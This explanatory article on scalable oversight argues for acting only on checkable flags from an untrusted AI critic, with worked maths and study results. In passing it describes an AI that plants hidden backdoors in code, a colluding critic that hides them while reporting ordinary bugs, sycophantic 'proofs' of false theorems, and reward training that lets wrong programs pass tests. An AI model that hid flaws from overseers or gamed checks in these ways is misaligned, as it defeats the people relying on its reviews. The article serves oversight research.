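# Using an untrusted AI to find flaws without relying on its all-clear verdicts

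## What does it mean to use an AI as a critic but not as a certifier?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that seeks to help people judge AI work they could not judge well unaided. One proposal in this field is to use an AI as a critic but not as a certifier. A referee for a mathematics journal both points out mistakes and recommends whether to accept the paper, but an AI used this way only points out mistakes. People check its objections and act on those that prove correct, while its approval does not change what they do next.

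The arrangement has three parties. The *author* is the person or AI system whose work is under review. The *critic* is the AI that looks for flaws in that work. The *checker* decides whether a particular objection is right, and may be a person, a program or a weaker AI model that people have reason to trust. The critic is *untrusted* in the sense that nobody knows whether it is competent and honest enough to be taken at its word, though it may be excellent.

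### Why people want the help

Developers train many AI systems by having people rate or compare outputs, then pushing the system towards whatever they rated well. People also approve the finished work when they decide to run the code or believe the proof. Both steps need a judge who can tell good work from bad. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) says that people already fail at two everyday tasks of this kind, finding every bug in a codebase and every factual error in a long essay. It warns that models may learn to produce work that looks good to people but contains errors they reliably miss.

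The amount of work to judge has since grown a lot. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announces a product for this problem, reports that code output per engineer at the company grew 200% in a year, and describes developers skimming many changes instead of reading them closely. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once in October 2026, about half of them unverified. Within days, three had failed because of a sign error and fourteen more had needed revision.

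A month later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in the form of roughly 17 million lines of code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that no human can digest this much code, but it is written in Lean, a language whose checking program can test each logical step. Alpöge concedes that the code is full of clutter and that the argument might shrink substantially, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Most proofs and programs come without a proof that a machine can check, so a human reader has to start from the text, which has become a poor guide to quality. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao points out that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, which warned readers, and that AI has made this signal unreliable.

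Work on AI criticism as a remedy began with two papers. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI language models to critique summaries and showed the critiques to the people evaluating the summaries.

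### One faulty step in a fifty-page proof

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that people may be unable to confirm that a 50-page proof is valid throughout, even when they can quite manageably check whether one step follows from the one before, once someone has alleged an error there.

Suppose that on page 31 of such a proof, the author relies on a lemma (a smaller result that the main one needs) stating that $n^2 + n + 41$ is prime for every whole number $n$ from 0 up. This holds for every value from 0 to 39, so a tired referee who tries a dozen cases will probably move on.

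The critic reports that the lemma is false. This report is a *flag*, a claim that the work has a specific flaw. So far it is only an untrusted system's assertion. But the critic also gives a value to try, $n = 40$. This value is a *witness*, evidence attached to a flag that lets the checker test the flag without judging the whole work. The sum comes to $1600 + 40 + 41 = 1681$, which is $41 \times 41$ and so not prime. The checker can confirm this in a minute with a pocket calculator, without reading the other 49 pages or trusting the critic. The flag is now an *upheld flag*, one that the checker has tested and found correct.

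Marro and colleagues give the checker's job a formal shape. A checker $V$ with a budget $B$ of time or effort receives a question $q$, an answer $a$ and a witness $w$, and returns one of three results:

$$\text{Check}_V(w; q, a, B) \in \{\text{upheld}, \text{rejected}, \text{unresolved}\}$$

The checker must be sound, meaning that it never upholds an invalid witness. It does not have to be able to answer $q$ or find the error without help. The third result covers cases where a budget runs out before the checker has decided whether the witness is valid.

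An upheld flag shows that a step in a proof is wrong, but the theorem may still be true. The author may need only values of $n$ below 40, for example, and a one-line repair saves the proof. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes how the developers of OSVerify, an AI tool for finding errors, ran it on eleven OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem in its field. According to Liu, whose group built the tool, it found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint and experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision.

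For a long program, the witness is usually an input that makes the program fail. If the critic claims that a login routine mishandles an empty password, the checker can test the claim by entering one. *SWE-Proof* (2026) pairs software tasks with formal specifications of what the code must do, and uses AI agents to attack those specifications. To show that a specification is weak, an attacker must supply a witness, in this case an incorrect program that passes the specification, because anyone can confirm the result by running the verifier. The attacker's opinion that the specification is weak is only a flag and does not count as a verdict.

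A very small witness can also refute a long-standing claim. The Jacobian conjecture, about when certain functions can be reversed, had been open in its general form since 1939. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that in July 2026 Alpöge, working with the model Claude Fable 5, found a counterexample in more than two dimensions that fits in a single social media post. Liu adds that Isabelle, a program for verifying proofs, confirmed it within a day, so nobody had to trust Claude or Alpöge to accept the counterexample.

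Suppose instead that the critic had reported that it examined the whole fifty-page argument and that the argument is correct, or had returned an empty list of flaws. Either response would be an *all-clear*, a critic's statement, or its silence taken as a statement, that the work has no flaw, and neither would give the checker a number to try.

Liu reports that he and two colleagues had an AI-assisted draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 55 years. Twelve independent rounds of AI checking, with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, found no error in it. OSVerify then found one, which affected three places in the draft. Confident wording doesn't make an all-clear more reliable either. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of AI agents searching for proofs, one AI verifier endorsed three attempts at an open problem, calling one of them "mathematically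 rigorous, complete". A verifier built on another company's model rejected all three.

Two numbers describe how good a critic is. Suppose the proof contains five flaws, and the critic raises four flags, three of them correct. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is three out of four, or 75%. Its *recall*, the share of the flaws that it flags, is three out of five, or 60%, so its miss rate is 40%. (With many proofs instead of one, researchers often count flawed proofs rather than individual flaws.) The checker tests the flags anyway, and so learns the precision. Measuring recall requires knowing about the two flaws the critic missed, and nobody knows about them if the proof hasn't been verified.

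Users can often choose between fewer false alarms and wider coverage. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for the company's reviewing tool, describes an effort setting for reviews that a programmer runs locally. At the low end, the tool reports only the findings it rates most certain, which means fewer false alarms, while higher settings widen the coverage.

### Three reasons for distrust

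An AI critic may lack the skill to find a flaw. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) tested AI models on published economics papers whose errors its author had helped to find or correct. One of them, a 1985 paper by Jean Tirole, had gone unchallenged for some forty years. Every model began by endorsing Tirole's flawed proof, and none located a true error without substantial human guidance. Once a person suspected an error, the models helped somewhat by making it easier to check. The author picked the few papers by hand, so the results don't show how common this failure is.

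Training may also have taught the critic to please, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A system trained on human ratings learns, among other things, what people like to hear, and authors like to hear that their work is sound. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, cites a 2025 benchmark that gave models theorems altered to be false. The strongest model tested still produced a confident "proof" about 29% of the time. Those models were acting as authors, not critics, and the figure is a year old. Still, if a model will "prove" a false theorem because the user asked for a proof, it seems unwise to rely on it to tell that user when a proof fails. Ratings that reward a critic for finding something could also teach it to invent flaws.

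The remaining possibility is that the critic has its own aims and misleads people on purpose. *When AI critique works even with misaligned models* describes a thought experiment of this kind, in which an AI writes code containing a backdoor, a hidden way for an intruder to get in. The human overseer cannot see the backdoor by reading the code, but could check an explanation of it. A critic that shares the coding AI's aims could earn a good reputation by describing every backdoor of the type that humans plant, while leaving out the ones that no human would have found.

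A critic may report no problems because it lacks the skill to find them, because it tends to tell users what they hope to hear, or because it has aims of its own. The report looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. If the critic lacks skill, a better model helps, and several attempts may too. If it tends to please users, the remedy is to change what training rewards or to avoid telling it what answer the user hopes for. These remedies do little against a critic with aims of its own, and more skill could make that problem worse, since a more capable critic can better judge which flaws it can safely leave out. An argument that an AI critic is reliable enough, or that some safeguard fixes it, therefore has to specify which cause it addresses. Often nobody knows which cause applies to a given model, and more than one may.

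### The proposal

The rule is short: act on upheld flags, and let an all-clear change nothing.

In a review of the fifty-page proof, the critic searches for flaws and attaches a witness to each flag, and the checker tests the flags. If one holds up, the proof goes back to the author, who repairs the lemma or gives up the theorem. A flag that the checker rejects does not change the proof's standing, and neither does an all-clear from the critic. A journal that required two human referees still requires two, and they read just as closely as before. An all-clear is not a reason to reject the proof either.

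The procedure therefore never approves anything. Approval has to come from human readers, tests, or a machine-checked proof. This applies to repairs as well. Liu describes a manuscript on a conjecture from 2022 in which OSVerify had found a major error. The model GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong with the repair. OSVerify then found another error, which invalidated the proof again. Under the rule, those three reviews would not have counted toward accepting the manuscript.

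Some researchers already work this way. *Dependency-Aware ROM/CBD Correctness Bounds for ML-KEM-768 at the Heuristic Failure Scale* (2026), a paper on how rarely an encryption scheme fails to decrypt, reports using AI models from several companies for "defect discovery" in its argument. The project did not count agreement among the models as proof. It closed an issue only after human review or a computation that anyone can rerun, and otherwise recorded the issue as an open limitation.

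Anthropic's reviewing tool comes close to being a critic but not a certifier. It comments on particular lines of a proposed change to a program, but its overall result is always "neutral", so by default it can neither approve nor block the change. This is stricter than the proposal in one respect, because even a correct finding doesn't block the change until a person or the team's own software acts on it. But the tool does display a notice when it finds no issues, and engineers decide how to interpret it.

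Using an AI as a critic differs from the common practice of using one as a grader. A grader reads the work and returns pass or fail, and people act on both answers. Saunders and colleagues trained their models on separate tasks that show the difference. The model acts as a grader when it receives a question and an answer and outputs yes or no to whether the answer contains flaws. It acts as a critic when it writes a critique of the answer, and as a checker when it also receives a critique and outputs whether that critique is valid and helpful. A grader's "fail" isn't a flag in the full sense because it doesn't include where to look. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* similarly uses a weak model "as a critic rather than as a labeler or judge", though its critic is meant to suggest a direction for revision, not to prove a fault.

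The same AI can fill either role, and a critic becomes a certifier when someone counts its lack of objections in an answer's favor. Marro and colleagues' benchmark ranks AI models by having them answer and attack each other's questions, and an answer wins the round if the attacker raises no objection. They acknowledge that a surviving answer has withstood scrutiny but may still be wrong. That is reasonable for ranking models over many rounds. But when someone has to decide whether to rely on one particular proof, the proposal doesn't count the attacker's silence as evidence that the proof is correct.

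## Why can a flag be trusted when an all-clear cannot?

In the fifty-page proof, the checker could settle the critic's flag with one multiplication, but an all-clear would have offered no specific calculation to check. The same critic, with the same skill and motives, could have sent either message. The flag makes a different kind of claim, which a checker can test far more easily.

### One bad step against four hundred good ones

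Suppose the proof has 400 steps. To say that it has a flaw is to say that at least one step fails. To say that it has no flaw is to say that all 400 hold. If $F(i)$ means "step $i$ fails", the two claims are

$$\exists i\; F(i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall i\; \neg F(i),$$

which read "there is a step that fails" and "every step holds". One example proves that some step fails. No single example proves that every step holds, and even 399 good steps don't, because the fault may be in the remaining one.

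Finding an example can be much harder than testing it. The critic may have tried thousands of values and dozens of other steps before finding $n = 40$, but the checker only has to repeat the calculation for $n = 40$. That calculation would give the same result even if the critic habitually lied or had picked numbers at random.

Anyone who acts on a flag with a witness therefore has to trust that the checker can multiply, but not that the critic is competent or means well. With an all-clear, the checker has to either take the critic's word or go through all 400 steps, in which case the critic has saved no work.

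Suppose an author claims that the solutions of $x^3 = x$ are 0 and 1. Substituting both values confirms that they work, but it cannot reveal that $-1$ is also a solution. If a critic points out $-1$, a checker can confirm the omission by substituting it. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI reasoning, makes the general point that the most common methods, such as substitution and sampling, can confirm proposed candidates but cannot prove that none is missing.

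In a research case Koren describes, Claude Opus 4.8 claimed that a certain adjustment to grades makes a student's choice of courses irrelevant to the result in every possible sample of grades. OpenAI's Codex, instructed to break the claim, found a three-student counterexample, and Koren weakened the claim to one about averages. This is a single case study, and Koren labels its mathematics unverified. Koren also says that a verifier's failure to break a claim does not certify the claim, because it shows only that the attempts made so far have failed.

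### Flaws need witnesses, and checkers must not uphold false ones

The argument rests on two conditions. Marro and colleagues require the checker to be sound, meaning that it never upholds an invalid witness. The work must also belong to what they call a *witness-admitting* domain, in which incorrect answers have witnesses that a checker can verify from a local excerpt of the answer. When both conditions hold, an upheld witness means that the answer is incorrect. If no witness turns up, people know only that the answer survived scrutiny. Marro and colleagues call this an "asymmetric but honest guarantee".

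The definition requires a witness to exist, but it doesn't require any critic to find it. The lemma about $n^2 + n + 41$ fails at 40, but the tired referee tried 3 and 7 and didn't find the counterexample. So even in mathematics, which fits the definition well, the lack of a reported flaw doesn't establish that the work is right.

Some work doesn't fit the definition at all. Marro and colleagues mention subjective evaluation, and claims that something exists where the author gives no way to construct it. Suppose an author claims that a conference can have a timetable without clashes, but doesn't supply one. If the claim is false, every possible timetable has a clash, so a critic who objects is now the one making a claim about every case. The author could have settled things with a single example, namely the timetable. The advantage belongs to whoever claims that something exists, and critics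 usually have it only because "there is a flaw" takes that form. (The critic may still have a witness against a step in the author's reasoning, even with none against the conclusion.)

A sound checker can leave many good flags unresolved, which wastes those flags but condemns no good work. Marro and colleagues also measured how well weak models judge critiques. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very weak model by current standards, answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, yet it agreed with a far stronger model on 95.3% of critiques. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure soundness, which depends on how often a checker accepts a bad witness, and the experiment had few bad witnesses. In the main experiment, panels of AI judges unanimously upheld 566 objections, unanimously rejected 10, and passed 44 to people, so a judge who upheld everything would also have agreed with most of those verdicts.

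Checkers in real use do reject correct work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers that developers use to train AI models. One study audited 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct. Most often, the checker had mishandled differences in language, formatting or notation, such as 1/2 instead of 0.5. Another study found that 61.9% of the tests language models had written to repair a benchmark were defective because they rejected the reference solution.

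*VerifierBench* (2026), which tests checking programs written by AI models, found that 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections came from programs that reject every submission, good or bad. The share varied with the model that wrote the programs. Anyone can expose such a program by giving it one answer they know to be right.

The AI-written tests in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) did much better. Only 0.7% to 2.3% were false, and most of the false ones demanded behavior that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords with characters the system can't encode. The researchers' test-running software caused more errors than the tests did. It silently failed every test of one type, and they noticed only when the AI that built the program rejected the resulting counterexamples.

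A failing test proves a flaw only if it checks for something the program ought to do and the program, not the test software, caused the failure. Letting the program's author try to reproduce the failure is an easy safeguard, since a false counterexample usually won't reproduce.

### How one-sided are real checks?

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, give the asymmetry a name and measure it. Their interest is in training models only on the answers that a check rejects. They define *one-sided verifiability* with two rates, and add a third that describes how much the check catches:

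$$q_{\text{neg}} = \Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{rejected}), \qquad q_{\text{pos}} = \Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}), \qquad r_{\text{neg}} = \Pr(\text{rejected} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

If a rejection counts as a flag and an acceptance as an all-clear, $q_{\text{neg}}$ is the critic's precision, $r_{\text{neg}}$ is its recall, and $q_{\text{pos}}$ is the chance that an answer given an all-clear is wrong. A check is one-sided when $q_{\text{neg}}$ is high but $q_{\text{pos}}$ is too large to ignore.

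Xu and colleagues measured the rates on answers from two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, using three kinds of check. For programming problems, the check was the few public tests supplied with each problem, and a program counted as correct if it passed the full test suite. (LiveCodeBench problems have an average of 2.6 public tests and 40 tests in the full suite.) For logic puzzles, a program tested whether the answer had the right format and used only allowed values, without using the puzzle's clues. For olympiad mathematics and science problems, the model searched its own answer for errors. The table gives the figure for Qwen3-4B first, then Qwen3-8B.

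| Benchmark | Check | Rejected answers that are wrong ($q_{\text{neg}}$), % | Accepted answers that are wrong ($q_{\text{pos}}$), % | Wrong answers that the check rejects ($r_{\text{neg}}$), % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (code) | Public tests | 100 / 100 | 64.5 / 66.8 | 87.9 / 82.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | Public tests | 100 / 100 | 24.0 / 25.9 | 89.2 / 88.0 |
| CodeContests (code) | Public tests | 100 / 100 | 20.7 / 19.7 | 91.3 / 91.4 |
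| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | Constraint checks | 100 / 100 | 73.0 / 77.5 | 34.8 / 56.2 |
| OlympiadBench | LLM verifier | 95.8 / 97.4 | 46.3 / 44.4 | 12.5 / 8.8 |

The 100% figures are guaranteed because the full test suite, which serves as the standard of truth, includes the public tests. Any program that fails a public test therefore fails the full suite too. A mistake in a public test would not show up in these figures.

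The chance that an accepted answer is wrong depends on both the check and how many answers were wrong to begin with. Public tests catch most wrong programs on both TACO and CodeContests, but for Qwen3-8B two thirds of the accepted programs on TACO are wrong, compared with a fifth on CodeContests. Most of this gap exists because more of the programs on TACO were wrong before testing, about 92% compared with 74% on CodeContests, as calculated from the published rates. An all-clear from the same kind of check is therefore much less reliable when the model writing the programs gets more of them wrong.

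A stronger critic with different instructions could do far better than this LLM verifier. The same small model, with extended reasoning switched off, wrote and verified the solutions. The prompt told the verifier to report only concrete errors that change the answer, and to accept the solution if a suspected problem was ambiguous, which probably helps explain both the high precision and the low recall. The numbers are still useful for seeing how flags and all-clears behave when recall is poor.

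### What silence is worth

Take 1,000 olympiad answers from Qwen3-8B. The figures that follow are arithmetic from the three published rates, which together determine the share of wrong answers, written here as $\pi$:

$$\pi = \frac{q_{\text{pos}}}{1 - r_{\text{neg}} + r_{\text{neg}}\, q_{\text{pos}} / q_{\text{neg}}} = \frac{0.444}{0.912 + 0.088 \times 0.444 / 0.974} \approx 0.466.$$

So about 466 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. The verifier flags 8.8% of those, which is 41, along with about one correct answer.

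| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 41 | 1 | 42 |
| Not flagged | 425 | 533 | 958 |
| Total | 466 | 534 | 1,000 |

Before the review, a randomly chosen answer has a 47% chance of being wrong. A flag raises that to 97%. An all-clear lowers it only to 44%, because the 958 answers without a flag include 425 wrong ones.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general case. Let $\pi$ be the chance of a flaw before the review, $r$ the critic's recall, and $f$ the share of sound items that it flags anyway. Then

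$$\Pr(\text{flaw} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

With $\pi = 0.466$, $r = 0.088$ and $f = 0.002$, this comes to 0.444, as in the table.

The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of a flaw divided by the chance of no flaw. A flag multiplies the odds by $r/f$, which is about 43 in this example. Silence multiplies them by $(1-r)/(1-f)$, about 0.91. A flag is strong evidence if false flags are rare enough, even if the critic misses most flaws, but silence is strong evidence only if recall is close to 100%. Even a critic that never raised a false flag would need a recall of about 98.8% for its silence to lower the chance of error from 47% to 1%.

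Testing the flags reduces $f$ but does not improve $r$. Each time the checker rejects a false flag, one fewer sound item is wrongly flagged, and a sound checker rejects every false flag. But a missed flaw produces no flag, so it never reaches the checker.

A long record of finding no flaws doesn't reveal $r$ either. Marro and colleagues point out that an answer can survive critique because the question was easy or because the critic missed a real error, and the record looks the same in both cases. They found signs of missed errors by comparing surviving answers to the same question. An AI judge found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%), and if the judge was right, at least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong. The rate was between 14.5% and 18.3% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and at most 0.4% when both answers came from the four strongest models. These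 rates don't give the miss rate, because two answers that agree can both be wrong, and strong models may share mistakes.

### Which recall belongs in the formula?

The $r$ in Bayes' rule has to be the critic's recall on the work under review, but people can measure only its average recall on other work.

An all-clear can become less reliable without any bad faith. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. If half of each model's answers are wrong and the verifier never rejects a correct one, an answer it accepts has a 24% chance of being wrong if it came from the weak model and a 45% chance if it came from the strong one. Someone who applied the weak model's figure to the strong model's answers, which are harder to judge, would underestimate the chance of error. Training can have a similar effect. After Xu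 and colleagues trained a model with a standard method that rewards passing the public tests, more of its wrong programs passed those tests.

A strategic critic can make the gap as wide as it likes. If flaws come in several kinds, with kind $k$ making up a share $w_k$ of them, the average recall is

$$r = \sum_k w_k\, r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the recall on that kind. Take a critic like the one in the thought experiment about backdoors, which leaves out those that no human would have found. It reviews 1,000 flawed programs, reports all 990 that contain ordinary bugs, and stays silent about the 10 that contain a hidden backdoor. Its average recall is 99% and its recall on hidden backdoors is zero.

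Suppose that 1% of new programs contain such a backdoor. When the critic flags nothing, a user who applies Bayes' rule with 99% recall will conclude that the chance of a backdoor has fallen to about 1 in 10,000, when it is still 1 in 100. In practice the user's mistake would be worse, because nobody else has found those 10 backdoors, so they wouldn't count as misses and the critic's measured recall would be 100%.

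Silence can even be a bad sign. If a critic raises petty objections to sound programs but stays silent about sabotaged ones, then $r$ is smaller than $f$ for sabotage, and by Bayes' rule its silence raises the probability of sabotage. The user can't exploit this without knowing the critic's strategy.

An upheld flag avoids the problem because its value doesn't depend on the critic's record. An all-clear would be equally safe only if the user had a guarantee that covered the worst case. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) set this standard in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* for a person who questions an AI about a claim. They warn that an AI checker's average performance "can hide systematic failures" that an adversary could exploit. They therefore ask for a limit on the chance of accepting a false claim, and the limit must hold whatever strategy the untrusted AI uses.

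### Unchecked objections and checkable approvals

Nothing guarantees that an LLM's flag is correct until somebody checks it, and an AI is not necessarily more reliable when it reports a flaw than when it gives an all-clear. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the structure of their LLM verifier stops it from rejecting valid solutions, so they measured its precision instead of assuming it.

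Gupta and Joshi report that AI verifiers tend to err by accepting too much, but they cite an exception. AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, those rates would make about 97% of its acceptances correct, but only about 71% of its rejections. The wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot than natural errors. Even so, the example shows that a flag can be less reliable than an all-clear, and a user who acted on every bare rejection would throw away a lot of good work.

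Koren treats each of the critic's findings as "a lead, never a verdict", since some turn out to be differences in convention or demands for needless generality. A specific objection at least gives the reader a place to look. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that when AI auditors were given a fabricated alarm that a safety check was missing from some code, they tended to look for the check and find it, but they often accepted fabricated assurances.

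Some all-clears can also come with evidence. A machine-checked proof is the strongest kind. Zhang and colleagues describe weaker evidence that a person can gather, such as by spot-checking a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. If the schedule has $J$ requirements and the organizer checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails that check with probability at least $1/J$. The AI can't lower this probability, because it doesn't know which requirement the organizer will pick.

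The number of random checks needed to find a flaw depends on how widely the flaws are spread. Suppose there are 50 requirements and the schedule breaks 10 of them. Fourteen independent random checks would miss all 10 less than 5% of the time (arithmetic). If the schedule breaks only one, the organizer would need 149 such checks for the same assurance, and would do better to check all 50 once. Zhang and colleagues add that each further check creates another chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim, because people make mistakes. An organizer who gets 99% of checks right would wrongly reject a perfect schedule about 13% of the time over 14 checks (arithmetic).

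For a few tasks, a quick mathematical test can catch even a single error. Suppose an AI claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, gives the table $C$. In Freivalds' test, the checker picks a random list $x$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Bx)$ with $Cx$, which takes much less work than multiplying the tables. If $C$ has even one wrong entry, the two results differ at least half the time. After five independent rounds, a wrong answer passes with a probability of at most $1/32$, provided the checker does the arithmetic correctly. The checker can therefore ignore the AI's statement that the product is correct. Most long proofs and programs have no test like this, and spot checks are worst at finding one bad line among thousands.

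## How good are AI critics at finding real flaws, and how often do they invent them?

Few studies measure both recall and precision. To measure recall, researchers often insert an error on purpose, called a *planted flaw*, and check whether the critic reports it. Measuring precision takes more labor because someone competent has to judge every flaw the critic reports, so there is much more evidence on how many flaws critics find than on how many they invent.

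### Summaries in 2022, code in 2024

Saunders and colleagues (2022) tested whether an AI's critiques help people find flaws. Labelers read a short text and a summary of one aspect of it, such as the setting of a story, and listed what was wrong with the summary. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the AI points out that the setting is a video game (the king is Minecraft Steve).

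Labelers who saw the model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws than labelers who worked alone. This held for summaries written by models, by people, and by people who were trying to mislead the reader. Each misleading summary contained a flaw its writer had chosen, and labelers who saw critiques found that flaw 50% more often.

Most of the flaws that the assisted labelers reported came from the model. They used about as many model critiques as the unassisted labelers found flaws, so they must have added only about half that number themselves, perhaps because the model had already listed the obvious ones. The results don't show how many bad critiques the labelers discarded, but there must have been some, since the critique task required the model to criticize even a perfect summary.

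Two years later, another OpenAI team studied invented flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticize code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would earn high ratings.

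Planting the bugs made the ratings more reliable, because a rater who knows where the bug is can tell whether a critique found it. In the team's automated tests, versions of CriticGPT trained only on unaltered programs did much worse.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on a typical program. The team thinks some people could beat the models, but considers these contractors typical of those OpenAI employs. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the model-written critique to the human one in 63% of comparisons.

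CriticGPT also invented bugs, much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues found that a critique with more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one or a nitpick. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

They built a way to adjust this trade-off without retraining the model. For each program, CriticGPT generated 28 candidate critiques, and a second model scored their quality. The system then chose the candidate with the highest value of

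$$\text{quality score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticized}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the system favor longer critiques, which catch more real flaws but also invent more and are less often right. The team did not know which value of $\lambda$ would be best for training other models.

In another test, contractors were given CriticGPT's critique as a draft they could edit. They often deleted comments and less often added any. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, so the people contributed mainly by removing bad flags. At a given level of comprehensiveness, the teams produced fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than the model did at any setting of $\lambda$.

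That is encouraging for a proposal in which people filter an AI's flags. But the teams still reported more invented bugs and nitpicks than people working alone did, so the contractors let some through. They could run the code, but they didn't have to confirm a bug with a failing input before keeping the comment.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it claimed to find a problem, a person rechecked the answer with the critique and, in 24% of cases, agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. So the critic found errors that people had missed, but reviewers found no serious problem in about three-quarters of the answers it flagged.

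### What experts think of AI objections to real papers

These models are now old, and the programs were short. Much of the newer evidence concerns scientific papers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers could open the supplementary files, run the papers' code, search the web and raise up to five criticisms per paper.

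A scientist from the same subfield judged whether each criticism's main point was correct and clear. If it was, the scientist also judged whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The scientists then picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The table shows averages over papers.

| Reviewer | Correct, % | Correct, significant and well supported, % |
|---|---|---|
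| Top-rated human | 92.3 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9 | 50.2 |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1 | 36.2 |

The AI reviewers were wrong or unclear in 14% to 18% of their criticisms, about twice as often as the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct criticisms were more often important. According to Kim and colleagues, most of the incorrect criticisms arose because the models didn't know a subfield's methodological conventions, lost track of material spread over a long paper and its supplements, or exaggerated minor issues.

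About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, close to the 84% for criticisms that a human reviewer had also made.

A second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms and disagreed with the first about correctness in 14% of cases, about as often as the AI reviewers were judged wrong. Some of the criticisms judged incorrect may therefore be open disputes. The limit of five criticisms probably helped the models too, given the CriticGPT results on long critiques.

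Nobody knows every flaw in the 82 papers, so the study couldn't measure recall in the sense used here. The models it tested date from late 2025, but the team also built an automatic test from the ratings and ran some newer models on it. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 50.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, 48.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 41.4% for GPT-5.4. These scores aren't comparable with the percentages in the table, but they leave plenty of room for improvement.

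*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial at AAAI-26, a major AI conference that reviewed submissions between August and November 2025. Each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labeled AI review in addition to its human reviews, at a cost of less than a dollar per paper. The AI reviews contained no score and no recommendation to accept or reject.

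Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, about a third of them on the AI reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors (by 0.22 points) and to dwell on minor issues (by 0.38). Participation was voluntary, and the ratings are impressions rather than checks of individual flags. Still, they match the pattern McAleese and colleagues found, in which AI critics catch more real errors but also raise more false or petty ones.

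### How many known errors do critics find?

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) measures recall on natural errors. Its benchmark, SPOT, contains 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged and that led to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3, the best of ten models from early 2025, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of its flags matched a known error.

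That precision is far below the 82% to 86% in the study of *Nature*-family papers, and better models explain only part of the gap. SPOT counts a flag as correct only if it matches an error on its list, so a sound objection to anything else counts as false. Son and colleagues defend this rule because their case studies suggested that unlisted genuine errors were very unlikely. The scientists in the *Nature* study accepted any criticism, however minor, if its main point was right. A critic can easily do well by one standard and badly by the other, and SPOT's standard matters more to someone deciding whether to withdraw a paper.

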